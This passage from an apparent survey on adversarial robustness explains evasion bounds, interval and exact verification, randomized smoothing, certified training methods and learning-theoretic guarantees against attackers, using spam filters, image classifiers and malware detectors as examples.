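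Suppose the blocked set is convex. The edited inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the original input. Each corner changes one feature, up or down, at cost $C$, so with $D$ features there are $2D$ corners. Every other point in the diamond is a weighted average of corners, so if the classifier blocks all the corners, by convexity it blocks the whole diamond, and the minimum evasion cost is more than $C$. If the classifier fails to block any one of the corners, the minimum evasion cost is at most $C$.

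The search repeats this test at the geometric mean of the current lower and upper bounds until they are within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Starting from bounds of 1 and 16, five rounds bring them within 10% of each other. With 1,000 features, each round tests 2,000 corners, so the search takes at most 10,000 queries. A defender concerned with a particular budget $B$ needs only one round, because testing the corners at cost $B$ shows whether any evasion within that budget exists.

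If the permitted set is the convex one, the best evasion may lie between corners. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised search that succeeds with high probability, but the number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. A defender who knows the permitted set can solve an ordinary convex optimisation problem instead.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of cost. Nelson and colleagues show that finding an evasion of near-minimal cost can take exponentially many queries when the blocked set is convex and the cost is Euclidean distance. The corner test still gives a bound, but it is weak because the largest Euclidean ball inside the diamond has a radius of only $C/\sqrt D$. With 10,000 features, if every corner at distance 100 is blocked, the test rules out evasions only up to distance 1.

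### Interval bounds and exact verification

Neural networks usually have no convex region to exploit, so defenders certify them by bounding the network's output directly. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, the quantity to bound is the lowest margin over the permitted set:

$$\min_{x'\in S(x)}\ \min_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_y(x')-f_j(x')\big].$$

If the minimum over $S(x)$ is positive, no permitted attack causes an error, because every such attack, including any not yet invented, produces some $x'$ in $S(x)$. A defender who cannot compute the minimum can use any positive lower bound on it.

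The cheapest such bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which takes the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Take a small spam filter with one input $x$, two ReLU neurons and a score that is positive for spam:

$$h_1=\max\{0,x\},\qquad h_2=\max\{0,x-1\},\qquad f=h_1-h_2+0.5 .$$

The original message has $x=1$. If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.5, then $x$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, $h_1$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The score is at least $0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, so the filter blocks the message after any such change.

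With a budget of 1, $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 2 and $h_2$ from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the score drops to $-0.5$, so IBP can no longer certify the message. The filter is still safe, because the true score never falls below 0.5. The bound combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs at $x=0$, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at $x=2$, and no message has both. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so IBP often fails to certify deep networks that are robust.

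Exact verification removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, the second neuron switches on at $x=1$. For $x$ between 0 and 1 it is off, so $h_2=0$ and the score is at least 0.5. For $x$ between 1 and 2, $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. Both cases are safe, so the message is too. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work this way on large networks. They compute somewhat tighter bounds than IBP's, discard every case these bounds prove safe, and split the rest further.

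The number of cases a verifier must check can double with every neuron that might be on or off. Researchers therefore set a time limit for each image and count the image as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used a limit of 1,000 seconds in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Checking the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change their comparison of training methods.

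### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's neurons, but it certifies a different classifier built from the original. This smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

Suppose one class wins on a fraction $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. An attacker who moves the input by a Euclidean distance $r$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. The change does the most damage if the boundary of the winning region is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's move. In that case the class's share falls to

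$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any other region of the same probability, the share falls by no more than this. The class therefore keeps its majority whenever $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the decision is safe from every change up to a distance of 0.64, whatever the original classifier looks like inside.

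The defender has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 1.23.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that smoothing works best for Euclidean distance. A limit on the change to each pixel is harder to handle because small changes to many pixels add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 levels out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. To guarantee the prediction up to that distance with $\sigma=0.5$, the winning class would need more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. A larger $\sigma$ lowers this requirement but makes the copies harder to classify.

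### Training networks that a verifier can certify

Networks that come out of ordinary adversarial training often resist attacks well but are very hard to certify. Certified training tries to fix this by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually the one from IBP. Tighter bounds exist, but De Palma reports that the loosest bounds have worked best in training because they change more smoothly as the parameters change. However, networks trained on IBP bounds alone lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images.

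Most recent methods therefore mix the bound with an attack. MTL-IBP minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,l_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,l_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $l_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an image found by PGD and $l_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss computed from the interval bounds. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around the attacked image. Two newer methods also learn from a "teacher", a network that has already had adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist pulls the new network's internal features towards the teacher's. AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original.

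The mixed losses do not prove robustness by themselves. If the attack loss is 0.1, the IBP loss is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the mixed loss is about 0.15, but the true worst-case loss could be anywhere between 0.1 and 5. Xu and Singh (2025) also point out in *Compression Aware Certified Training* that SABR's loss is not a sound approximation of robustness, since its small boxes leave out most of the permitted set. Only the verifier proves robustness, by checking the whole set after training. Its certificates are therefore valid even if a poor attack or a misleading teacher made the trained network worse.

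Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. As they reduced the weight on IBP, accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images rose, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A defender who chose $\alpha$ by measuring accuracy on attacked images would have picked a network for which the verifier could certify few predictions.

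### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy on the same networks

The table gives three accuracies for each network. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and attacked accuracy on images under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe from any change within the budget. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, as a fraction of its full range. The teachers are the adversarially trained networks from which the AD-CERT networks learned. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

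| Data and budget | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | none of 10 images | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 images | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
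| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 images | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | De Palma |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | De Palma |

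For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 with the smaller budget, the true worst-case accuracy is between 65.08%, the share of images the verifier proved robust, and 68.39%, the share on which AutoAttack found no error. For the 3.31% of images that make up the difference, it is unknown whether AutoAttack missed an error or the verifier failed to prove robustness that exists.

For the teacher on the same data, the upper limit is 72.41% but there is almost no lower limit. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each, so Melis and colleagues record a certified accuracy of about zero. Attacks on those images may still fail, and the teacher may well be more robust than the AD-CERT network, but nobody has proved it. Ten images are also a very small sample. Even if a network had a certified accuracy of 25%, the verifier would fail on all ten random images about one time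 in 18. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images each and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller budget, none with the larger, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

On MNIST, the results show that the AD-CERT network is more robust than the teacher. Its certified accuracy is 93.98%, so its worst-case accuracy is at least that high. The teacher's worst-case accuracy is at most 93.83%, its accuracy under attack.

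A small gap between attacked and certified accuracy shows that the evaluation is precise, but the network may still be weak. AD-CERT's gap on CIFAR-10 is under one point with the larger budget, where the network fails on more than six images in ten. A gap can widen while resistance to attacks barely changes. When Melis and colleagues trained their own CC-Dist network for the smaller budget, its attacked accuracy was 69.97%, close to De Palma's 70.62%. Its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, compared with De Palma's 64.43%. They suggest that a different teacher was the main reason for the difference.

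Progress at the larger budget has been slow. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.28% for plain IBP on CIFAR-10, about half a point below AD-CERT, though AD-CERT is about five points more accurate on clean images. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLU units, reaches 40.39%. Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods equally thoroughly and also found that results at larger budgets have stalled.

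Kaulen and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When the team used separate validation images instead, every method it tested on CIFAR-10 did worse. The individual certificates are still valid, but a verifier could probably certify a smaller share of new images than the published figures suggest.

### The set that a certificate covers

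A certificate holds however the attacker searches, but only if the real attack lies inside the certified set. AD-CERT's 65.08% holds against every attacker who changes each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, whatever their method or goal. It gives no assurance against an attacker who changes a few pixels by 20 levels.

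## What can be learned from an imperfect attacker

Certificates and attack programs both require the defender to specify $S(x)$ in advance. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls the usual focus on one type of change a major drawback, because a learner cannot realistically know which type attackers will use. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro ask what a learner can guarantee if it never sees $S(x)$ and can only query an attacker.

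### Three ways to consult an attacker

A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled message. It either returns a permitted edit that the classifier mislabels or confirms that no such edit exists. Whoever builds the oracle must specify the set of permitted edits, $S(x)$, but the learning algorithm does not need access to it. An exact verifier can serve as the oracle when it finishes in time.

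An imperfect attacker is any attack program that may miss edits that would work, such as PGD.

With live access, the defender deploys a filter and real attackers try to evade it. Each time an attack succeeds, the learner sees the edited message, finds out its true label and updates the filter.

| Access | What the guarantee limits | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle | Worst-case error rate on new messages | Every attacker confined to $S(x)$ |
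| Imperfect attacker | Error rate on new messages under that attacker | Only the attacker the learner queried |
| Live attackers | Total number of successful attacks | Every attacker confined to $S(x)$, including adaptive ones |

The main results assume that some classifier in the chosen class labels every message correctly after every permitted edit. Learning theorists call this the realizable case.

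### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two measures of a class of classifiers determine how much the learner needs. One example is the class of filters that give each message a whole-number score from 1 to 1,023 and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold. The threshold can take 1,024 values, from 1, which flags everything, to 1,024, which flags nothing.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Some thresholds flag a score of 300 and others let it through, so the class can label one input both ways. With scores of 300 and 700, no threshold flags the first and lets the second through. The VC dimension is therefore 1, however many thresholds there are. Without attacks, a class with a low VC dimension can be learned from few random examples.

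The Littlestone dimension applies when an opponent chooses the inputs one at a time, in response to earlier labels. Suppose the first input is a score of 512. Thresholds 1 to 512 flag it and the other 512 do not, so either label leaves half the thresholds possible. The opponent keeps picking the score that splits the remaining thresholds in half, and after ten rounds only one threshold remains. Every sequence of ten labels fits some threshold, so the Littlestone dimension is 10. In general, it is the depth of the largest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of labels fits some classifier in the class.

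Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s that this number is also the smallest limit on errors that an online learner can guarantee in the realizable case, whatever order the inputs come in. An online learner predicts each input's label, then sees the correct label and updates.

### How often live attackers can succeed

Theorem 8 of Montasser and colleagues applies Littlestone's limit on an online learner's errors to live attacks. Some classifier in the class labels every edited message in the sequence correctly. The limit holds for any such sequence, even if an attacker chooses it, so an optimal learner suffers at most as many successful attacks as the Littlestone dimension.

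With 1,024 possible thresholds, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, counting both spam it lets through and legitimate messages it blocks. It first sets the threshold at 513, so a spammer who edits a message down to 512 gets through. Only thresholds from 1 to 512 would have caught that message, so the learner discards the rest and moves the threshold to 257. Each further mistake eliminates at least half the remaining thresholds. After ten, only one is left, and by assumption it makes no errors.

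The limit assumes that the defender updates the filter after every success. If updates happen nightly, a spammer who finds a working message in the morning can send it a million times before the filter changes. The defender also has to notice each success, and cannot tell whether it was the last, because the next one could come years later.

Theorem 9 shows that if a class contains $k$ thresholds, then for any learner there is a threat model and an attacker that succeeds at least $\tfrac12\log_2(k-1)$ times. With 1,024 thresholds, that attacker succeeds at least five times even if the learner knows the exact distribution of unedited messages, so collecting more of them cannot remove the problem. This lower bound is weak for classes in general. A class with a Littlestone dimension of 1,024 is only guaranteed to contain ten thresholds, which guarantees the attacker two successes, while the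 upper bound is 1,024.

Results on related problems are closer to the upper bound. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers an oracle that returns errors near a given input, and proves that the number of queries must grow in proportion to a restricted form of the Littlestone dimension. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the learner proposes a classifier and receives an input that the classifier gets wrong. The opponent must choose this input by a rule that treats the proposed classifier and the true one interchangeably, but for every finite class, some such rule still forces a number of rounds proportional to the Littlestone dimension. Neither setting matches live attacks on messages from a fixed source, so the gap that Theorem 9 leaves is still open.

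Braverman and colleagues also show that a learner can make many more errors if it may only propose classifiers from the class, as when a defender keeps retraining the same type of model. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 phrases marks a message as spam, and each filter in the class flags one phrase. The Littlestone dimension is 1. A learner can deploy a filter that flags nothing and identify the spam phrase from the first spam message containing just one of the phrases. But that filter is outside the class, and a learner that must always flag some phrase can make 1,023 errors, because the opponent can answer each wrong guess with a legitimate message containing the guessed phrase, which rules out only that phrase. The threshold filters avoid this problem because the optimal learner always chooses a threshold.

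### Thresholds on a continuous scale

If the score can take any real value, there is always another threshold between any two, so the opponent can keep splitting the remaining range forever. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1, and Theorem 8 gives no limit. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, note that an opponent can then force any learner to make infinitely many errors, even though a perfect threshold exists. The same thing happened when retraining moved a threshold from 6.5 to 5.75 to 5.375 without finishing.

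Knowing the threat model does not necessarily help. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives the exact number of errors that an optimal learner makes if it knows $S(x)$ and sees the original message after each round. This number is a variant of the Littlestone dimension and can be infinite for thresholds on the real line. Suppose spammers can lower a score by up to 3, and the learner knows only that the right threshold is between 5 and 8. A message that arrives with a score of 6.5 could be legitimate and unedited, or it could be spam that started at 9.5. Whichever label the learner predicts, the other may be correct, and half the range of possible thresholds remains.

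A margin around the right threshold restores the limit on the learner's errors. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and no message, edited or not, scores within 0.01 of the right threshold. Then one of the 50 thresholds 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 labels every message correctly, and a learner that considers only those 50 makes at most five errors.

Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy prove a more general bound for a learner that competes with the best classifier in the class. They charge the competing classifier with an error whenever some input within distance $\gamma$ of the message would get the wrong label. Over $T$ messages, the learner's expected number of errors exceeds the competitor's by at most

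$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln(eN/d)},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $N$ is the number of balls of radius $\gamma$ needed to cover the inputs. For 10,000 messages, $d=1$ and $N=50$, this is about 222. The bound does not require a margin, but it becomes weak if spammers often edit messages to score very close to the right threshold, because every such message counts as an error for the competitor too.

### Releasing a classifier that has survived enough attacks

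Many defenders want to finish training before they deploy anything. For them, Theorem 12 of Montasser and colleagues turns the limit on live attacks into a training method. They use the longest-survivor technique, which Gallant published in 1986:

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier and a count of zero.
2. Take a new labelled message and run the attacker on it against the current classifier.
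3. If the classifier gets the result wrong, update it and reset the count to zero. Otherwise add one to the count.
4. Release the classifier when the count reaches $k=\dfrac1\varepsilon\ln\dfrac{D}{p}$.

Here $D$ is the Littlestone dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the defender will accept and $p$ is the permitted risk that the guarantee fails.

If the attacker succeeds against a classifier more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the classifier survives $k$ attacks in a row with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k\le e^{-\varepsilon k}=p/D$. The learner makes at most $D$ updates, and after $D$ updates its classifier makes no more errors. So the attacker can exceed a success rate of $\varepsilon$ against at most $D$ classifiers, and the probability that any of them survives $k$ attacks in a row is at most $p$.

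For the 1,024 thresholds, with an accepted error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, a classifier must survive 530 attacks in a row. The method tries at most 11 classifiers, so it needs at most 5,830 messages and as many attacks. In general, both numbers are at most on the order of $\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{D}{p}$.

The messages must be new each time, but the guarantee then covers future messages from the same source, whereas RAD's bound covers only the training items.

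Nobody has a useful limit on online errors for a large neural network, but a defender can still use the survival test. If the defender decides in advance to try at most 50 networks, each must survive $100\ln(50/0.05)$, or 691, attacks for the same 1% error rate and 95% confidence. This version does not require a perfect classifier to exist, but all 50 networks may fail, leaving the defender with nothing to release.

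As stated, Theorem 12 requires only that the class contain a classifier against which the attacker almost never succeeds, but the proof makes the stronger assumption that some classifier in the class is right after every permitted edit. The first condition can hold without the second when the attacker is imperfect, because the attacker may find an edit that fools one classifier and miss the same edit when it would fool another.

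In the phrase-counting filter, suppose the attacker's search cuts the spam message's count from 8 to 4 when the threshold is 6.5 but fails when it is 5.5. The attacker never succeeds against the threshold of 5.5, so the stated condition holds. But a learner that starts at 6.5 soon receives spam with a count of 4 and legitimate mail with a count of 5, and no threshold classifies both correctly. The limit on updates then no longer applies, and the method may never release a filter.

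### Why the guarantee does not extend to a stronger attacker

The 530 failed attacks are evidence of how often one attacker succeeds against the released classifier. A second attacker might behave identically during training but also know a trick that works on every message and that the first attacker never tries. Both attackers would produce the same 530 failures, so no analysis of those results can show whether such a trick exists. The classifier's error rate could be below 1% against the first attacker and 100% against the second.

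Gaps of nearly this size occur in practice. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM, a survival test using FGSM would have correctly estimated the error rate under FGSM at about 5%, but PGD caused an error on every image.

The guarantee also requires the attacker to stay the same, so it no longer applies if a spammer studies the released filter and changes tactics. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but point out that the method works with any attacker, so a defender who learns of a new attack can run the method again with it. The defender can also use a combination of attack programs, as AutoAttack does, but the guarantee then covers only those programs.

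### What a perfect attack oracle adds

A perfect oracle removes this weakness because it confirms that a message is safe only if no permitted edit can fool the classifier. Montasser and colleagues describe a simple algorithm, CycleRobust, that goes through the training messages repeatedly, queries the oracle about each one and updates an online learner after every error. It stops after a full pass without errors. With 1,000 messages and a Littlestone dimension of 10, it needs at most 11 passes, or 11,000 queries. Unlike RAD's limit on the number of rounds, this limit does not grow with the number of possible attacks.

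The worst-case error rate on new messages is at most $\varepsilon$ if there are on the order of $(D+\log(1/p))/\varepsilon$ training messages. If no classifier in the class is perfect, a related algorithm achieves a worst-case error rate within $\varepsilon$ of twice the lowest possible.

An oracle that finds a classifier's errors near its training examples provides information that correct labels alone may not. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) examines rules that flag an input only if certain features are all present. When inputs are uniformly distributed, asking for the correct labels of points near the training examples does not help the learner learn to withstand larger changes. Access to the oracle does make robust learning possible.

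CycleRobust requires more samples than necessary when the Littlestone dimension is much larger than the VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues give a second algorithm whose sample size depends on the VC dimension instead, but its number of queries grows exponentially. They asked whether a polynomial number would be enough. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that it is, although the number of queries is still proportional to the Littlestone dimension.

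The new method draws many random resamples of the training data, trains a classifier on each to minimize worst-case error, and takes a majority vote. With a perfect oracle, CycleRobust can do the training. Voting helps because different classifiers tend to have different weaknesses. Suppose every spam message can be edited in three ways, each of which gets past a different one of three filters. An attacker can get every message past any single filter, but no edit gets past two of them, so the majority vote blocks all the spam. The vote's worst-case error rate falls in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of training examples. In earlier bounds, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with $d$.

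The number of classifiers in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. For linear filters, the two dimensions are about the same. For some classes with VC dimension $d$, the dual is as high as $2^{d+1}-1$, or 1,023 when $d=9$. Montasser proves that for such classes, a learner that trains fewer classifiers than this can fail, however many examples it has.

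### When the defender knows a family of threat models

If the threat model could be anything, even a perfect oracle is not enough for a class with infinite Littlestone dimension, such as thresholds on the real line. But defenders usually know something about the threat model. They may know that spammers delete phrases without knowing how many. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true threat model belongs to a known family.

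The easiest case is an ordered family, in which each threat model allows every attack that the smaller ones allow. If the class has a finite VC dimension and some classifier is perfect under the true threat model, the learner needs no attacker. It finds the largest threat model for which some classifier makes no errors on the training data, and uses that classifier as the basis for its own. In the phrase-counting filter, a threshold can stop spammers who delete up to two phrases, but not those who delete three, because three deletions would lower the spam's count to 5, the same as a legitimate message's. The learner therefore plans for two deletions and sets the threshold at 5.5. RAD stopped at 6.5 when its attacker deleted only one phrase.

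Without a perfect classifier, this approach can fail even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Suppose the best filter against spammers who delete one phrase blocks no legitimate mail, while the best filter against spammers who delete four phrases blocks 5% of it. The learner cannot tell from unedited messages which spammers the filter will face, so it cannot tell whether the extra protection justifies blocking legitimate mail. A perfect oracle solves this problem by letting the learner run a binary search for the true threat model. With $m$ training messages, the search needs at most about $m^2$ queries.

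A defender might also not know whether spammers delete suspicious phrases or add harmless ones, which gives two ordered families. Lechner and colleagues show that examples alone can then be insufficient for learning, even if a perfect classifier exists. They also show that a perfect oracle again makes learning possible for any finite number of ordered families.

For some families, even access to the oracle is not enough to find a robust classifier. Suppose one class has its only input at $-3$ on the real line and the other has its only input at 3. The attacker can move the first by up to $a$ and the second by up to $b$, and the learner knows only that $a+b=6$. The two ranges meet at a single point, and only a threshold at that point is safe. Each query narrows down where the point is, but no finite number of queries can locate it exactly. At any other threshold, the attacker causes errors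 on half of all inputs.

The learner can succeed in this example if it may abstain. Lechner and colleagues count abstaining as an error on an unedited input but not on an edited one. The learner trains one classifier to withstand changes to the first input and another to withstand changes to the second. It gives a label where the two agree and abstains elsewhere, which here means between $-3$ and 3. The learner needs no attacker to do this. In a spam filter, abstaining could mean sending the message to a human reviewer, so the guarantee limits the number of wrong labels but not the reviewers' workload.

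Ashkezari extends the idea of a known family to live attacks. The algorithm runs one online learner per candidate threat model, follows their majority vote, and drops every learner that makes an error. When none are left, it brings them all back. The learner with the true threat model makes at most $L$ errors, where $L$ is Ashkezari's variant of the Littlestone dimension for that threat model, so the cycle can restart at most $L$ times.

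The printed limit on total errors, $(L+1)\log|G|$ for a family $G$, is slightly too low. It gives zero errors for a single candidate, although an attacker can force $L$. The proof omits the error that removes the last learner in each cycle. Counting it gives

$$(L+1)\big(\lfloor\log_2|G|\rfloor+1\big)-1 .$$

With $L=10$ and four candidates, the learner makes at most 32 errors, even if the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If the Littlestone dimension is below 32, the defender does better by ignoring the candidates and relying on Theorem 8. Ashkezari's learner must also see the original version of each message after the round, but a spam filter normally receives only the edited one. Ashkezari leaves open whether a learner can do without the originals.

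## Attackers who can make changes the training attack did not include

Most defenders train against one threat model and deploy the result, because they have neither a perfect attack oracle nor a reliable list of possible threat models. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the set of changes used in training the source threat model, $S(x)$, and the set available to the real attacker the target threat model, $T(x)$. They look for a limit on how much worse the classifier can do when $T(x)$ is larger than $S(x)$.

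### When a bound for the source covers the target

Let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be the worst-case risk $R_{\max}$ with the maximum taken over $S(x)$ and over $T(x)$. If every edit in $T(x)$ also belongs to $S(x)$, then

$$R_T\le R_S ,$$

because extra options can only raise a maximum. A bound for spammers who delete up to four phrases therefore also holds for spammers who delete up to two, whatever their goals.

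To use this rule, the defender needs an upper bound on $R_S$. Certificates can provide one, but PGD gives only a lower bound. The rule also depends on considering the worst-case attack. If a model instead predicts one particular response from each attacker, its predictions can be wrong because it allows the attacker too much freedom.

A classifier that withstands the source attack used in training can still fail against a target attack that allows more changes. Suppose a spam filter trained against a spammer who only adds words has learned to ignore harmless words altogether. If the filter detects all the spam by the word "prize", its error rate on spam is 0% under the source attack and 100% under a target attack that can also respell the word as "pr1ze".

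*REPLICANT* (2026) found a gap almost this large in seven Android malware detectors. During adversarial training, the simulated attacker could use only half of the available program modifications. An attacker limited to the same half then evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. When the detectors were trained with a weaker attack program, these rates were 49.5% and 96.1%, respectively. The stronger training attack therefore lowered the evasion rate by about 41 percentage points when the attacker was limited to the same half, but by only about 5 when the attacker had the full set. Reducing search error helped little when the defender's threat model left out modifications the attacker could use.

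Enlarging the source to contain every plausible target is not always possible. Image attacks usually have a budget under some norm. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel value by up to the budget, while an $\ell_2$ attack can move the image by up to a given Euclidean distance. An $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5 can change one pixel value by half its full range. An $\ell_\infty$ threat model that contains this attack must allow the same change to every pixel value. No classifier could be robust under that threat model, because the attacker could turn any image into the same uniform grey.

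### How far the risk can rise

The defender measures the risk on training data under the source, $R_S^{\text{train}}$, but cares about the risk on new data under the target. The difference has two parts:

$$R_T-R_S^{\text{train}}=\underbrace{(R_T-R_S)}_{\text{threat-model gap}}+\underbrace{(R_S-R_S^{\text{train}})}_{\text{sampling gap}} .$$

Suppose the error rate under the source is 5% on training messages and 12% on new ones, and the error rate under the target is 60%. The sampling gap is 7 points and the threat-model gap is 48. More training messages should shrink the sampling gap, but they contain no information about edits outside the source.

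To bound the threat-model gap, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final part $u$, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of $h$ is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the features of any two permitted edits:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z,z'\in T(x)}\|h(z)-h(z')\|_2\Big].$$

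They assume that the loss and $u$ are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. Let these multiples be $K_l$ and $K_u$. Theorem 4.2 states that if $T(x)$ contains $S(x)$,

$$R_T-R_S\ \le\ K_l K_u\,V(h,T).$$

The proof compares the most damaging edit in $T(x)$ with the most damaging edit in $S(x)$. Their losses differ by at most $K_l$ times the distance between their class scores, and that distance is at most $K_u$ times the distance between their features. Because both edits belong to $T(x)$, their feature distance is at most the largest feature distance between any two edits in $T(x)$. Averaging over inputs gives the theorem. If training produces low variation only with some probability, the bound holds with the same probability.

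In the earlier filter, suppose the source attacker can add only "agenda", and the target attacker can also add "meeting". The feature is the score, and with the hinge loss both multiples are 1. The source attacker can produce scores of 3 and 1.5, and the target attacker can also produce 1 and $-0.5$. The worst hinge loss is 0 for the source attacker and 1.5 for the target attacker, a gap of 1.5. The variation across the target is 3.5, so the theorem holds, but its bound is larger than the gap.

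Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also prove a tighter bound. For each target edit, they measure the distance in feature space to the nearest source edit, and they replace the variation with the largest of these distances. In the example, the score of $-0.5$ is 2 away from the nearest source score, 1.5, so the bound falls from 3.5 to 2. Their proof holds even if the target only overlaps the source. If the source contains the target, every distance is zero and the bound reduces to $R_T\le R_S$.

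### Estimating target variation from the source

Neither bound is any use to a defender who does not know $T(x)$. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, which limits the variation across the target by the variation across the source. It must satisfy

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the chosen class},$$

and it must be increasing, with $s(v)\ge v$, $s(0)=0$ and values that approach zero as $v$ does. If such a function exists, the threat-model gap is at most $K_lK_u\,s(V(h,S))$. The defender can then lower the bound by reducing variation across the source, without knowing what the target is.

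If the source contains only the original input, as in ordinary training without attacks, no expansion function exists except for restricted classes of extractors, such as those with constant output. Every extractor then has zero variation across the source, but the variation across the target can be large, which contradicts $s(0)=0$. The same problem can arise when the source includes attacks. For example, the filter that ignores harmless words has zero variation for a spammer who can only add words, but a variation of 3.5 for one who can also write "pr1ze".

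For linear extractors, $h(x)=Wx+b$, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that an expansion function exists when the source is a ball under one norm and the target adds a ball under the same or another norm. They assume that the condition number of $W$ is at most $B$. This is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and so compares how strongly $W$ stretches changes in different directions. For Euclidean balls with budgets $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the variation across the source is at least $2\varepsilon_1\sigma_{\min}$ and the variation across the target is at most $2\varepsilon_2\sigma_{\max}$, so

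$$V(h,T)\ \le\ B\,\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}\,V(h,S).$$

The limit on the condition number is unnecessary. Doubling an edit doubles its effect on a linear extractor, so raising the budget from $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_2$ multiplies the variation by exactly $\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1$. For two different norms, the variation grows by at most the factor needed to scale up the source ball until it contains the target ball. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74. That is 3.48 times an $\ell_2$ source budget of 0.5, so the variation grows by a factor of at most 3.48. The argument works because a ball contains small changes in every direction, unlike the edits available to a spammer who only adds words.

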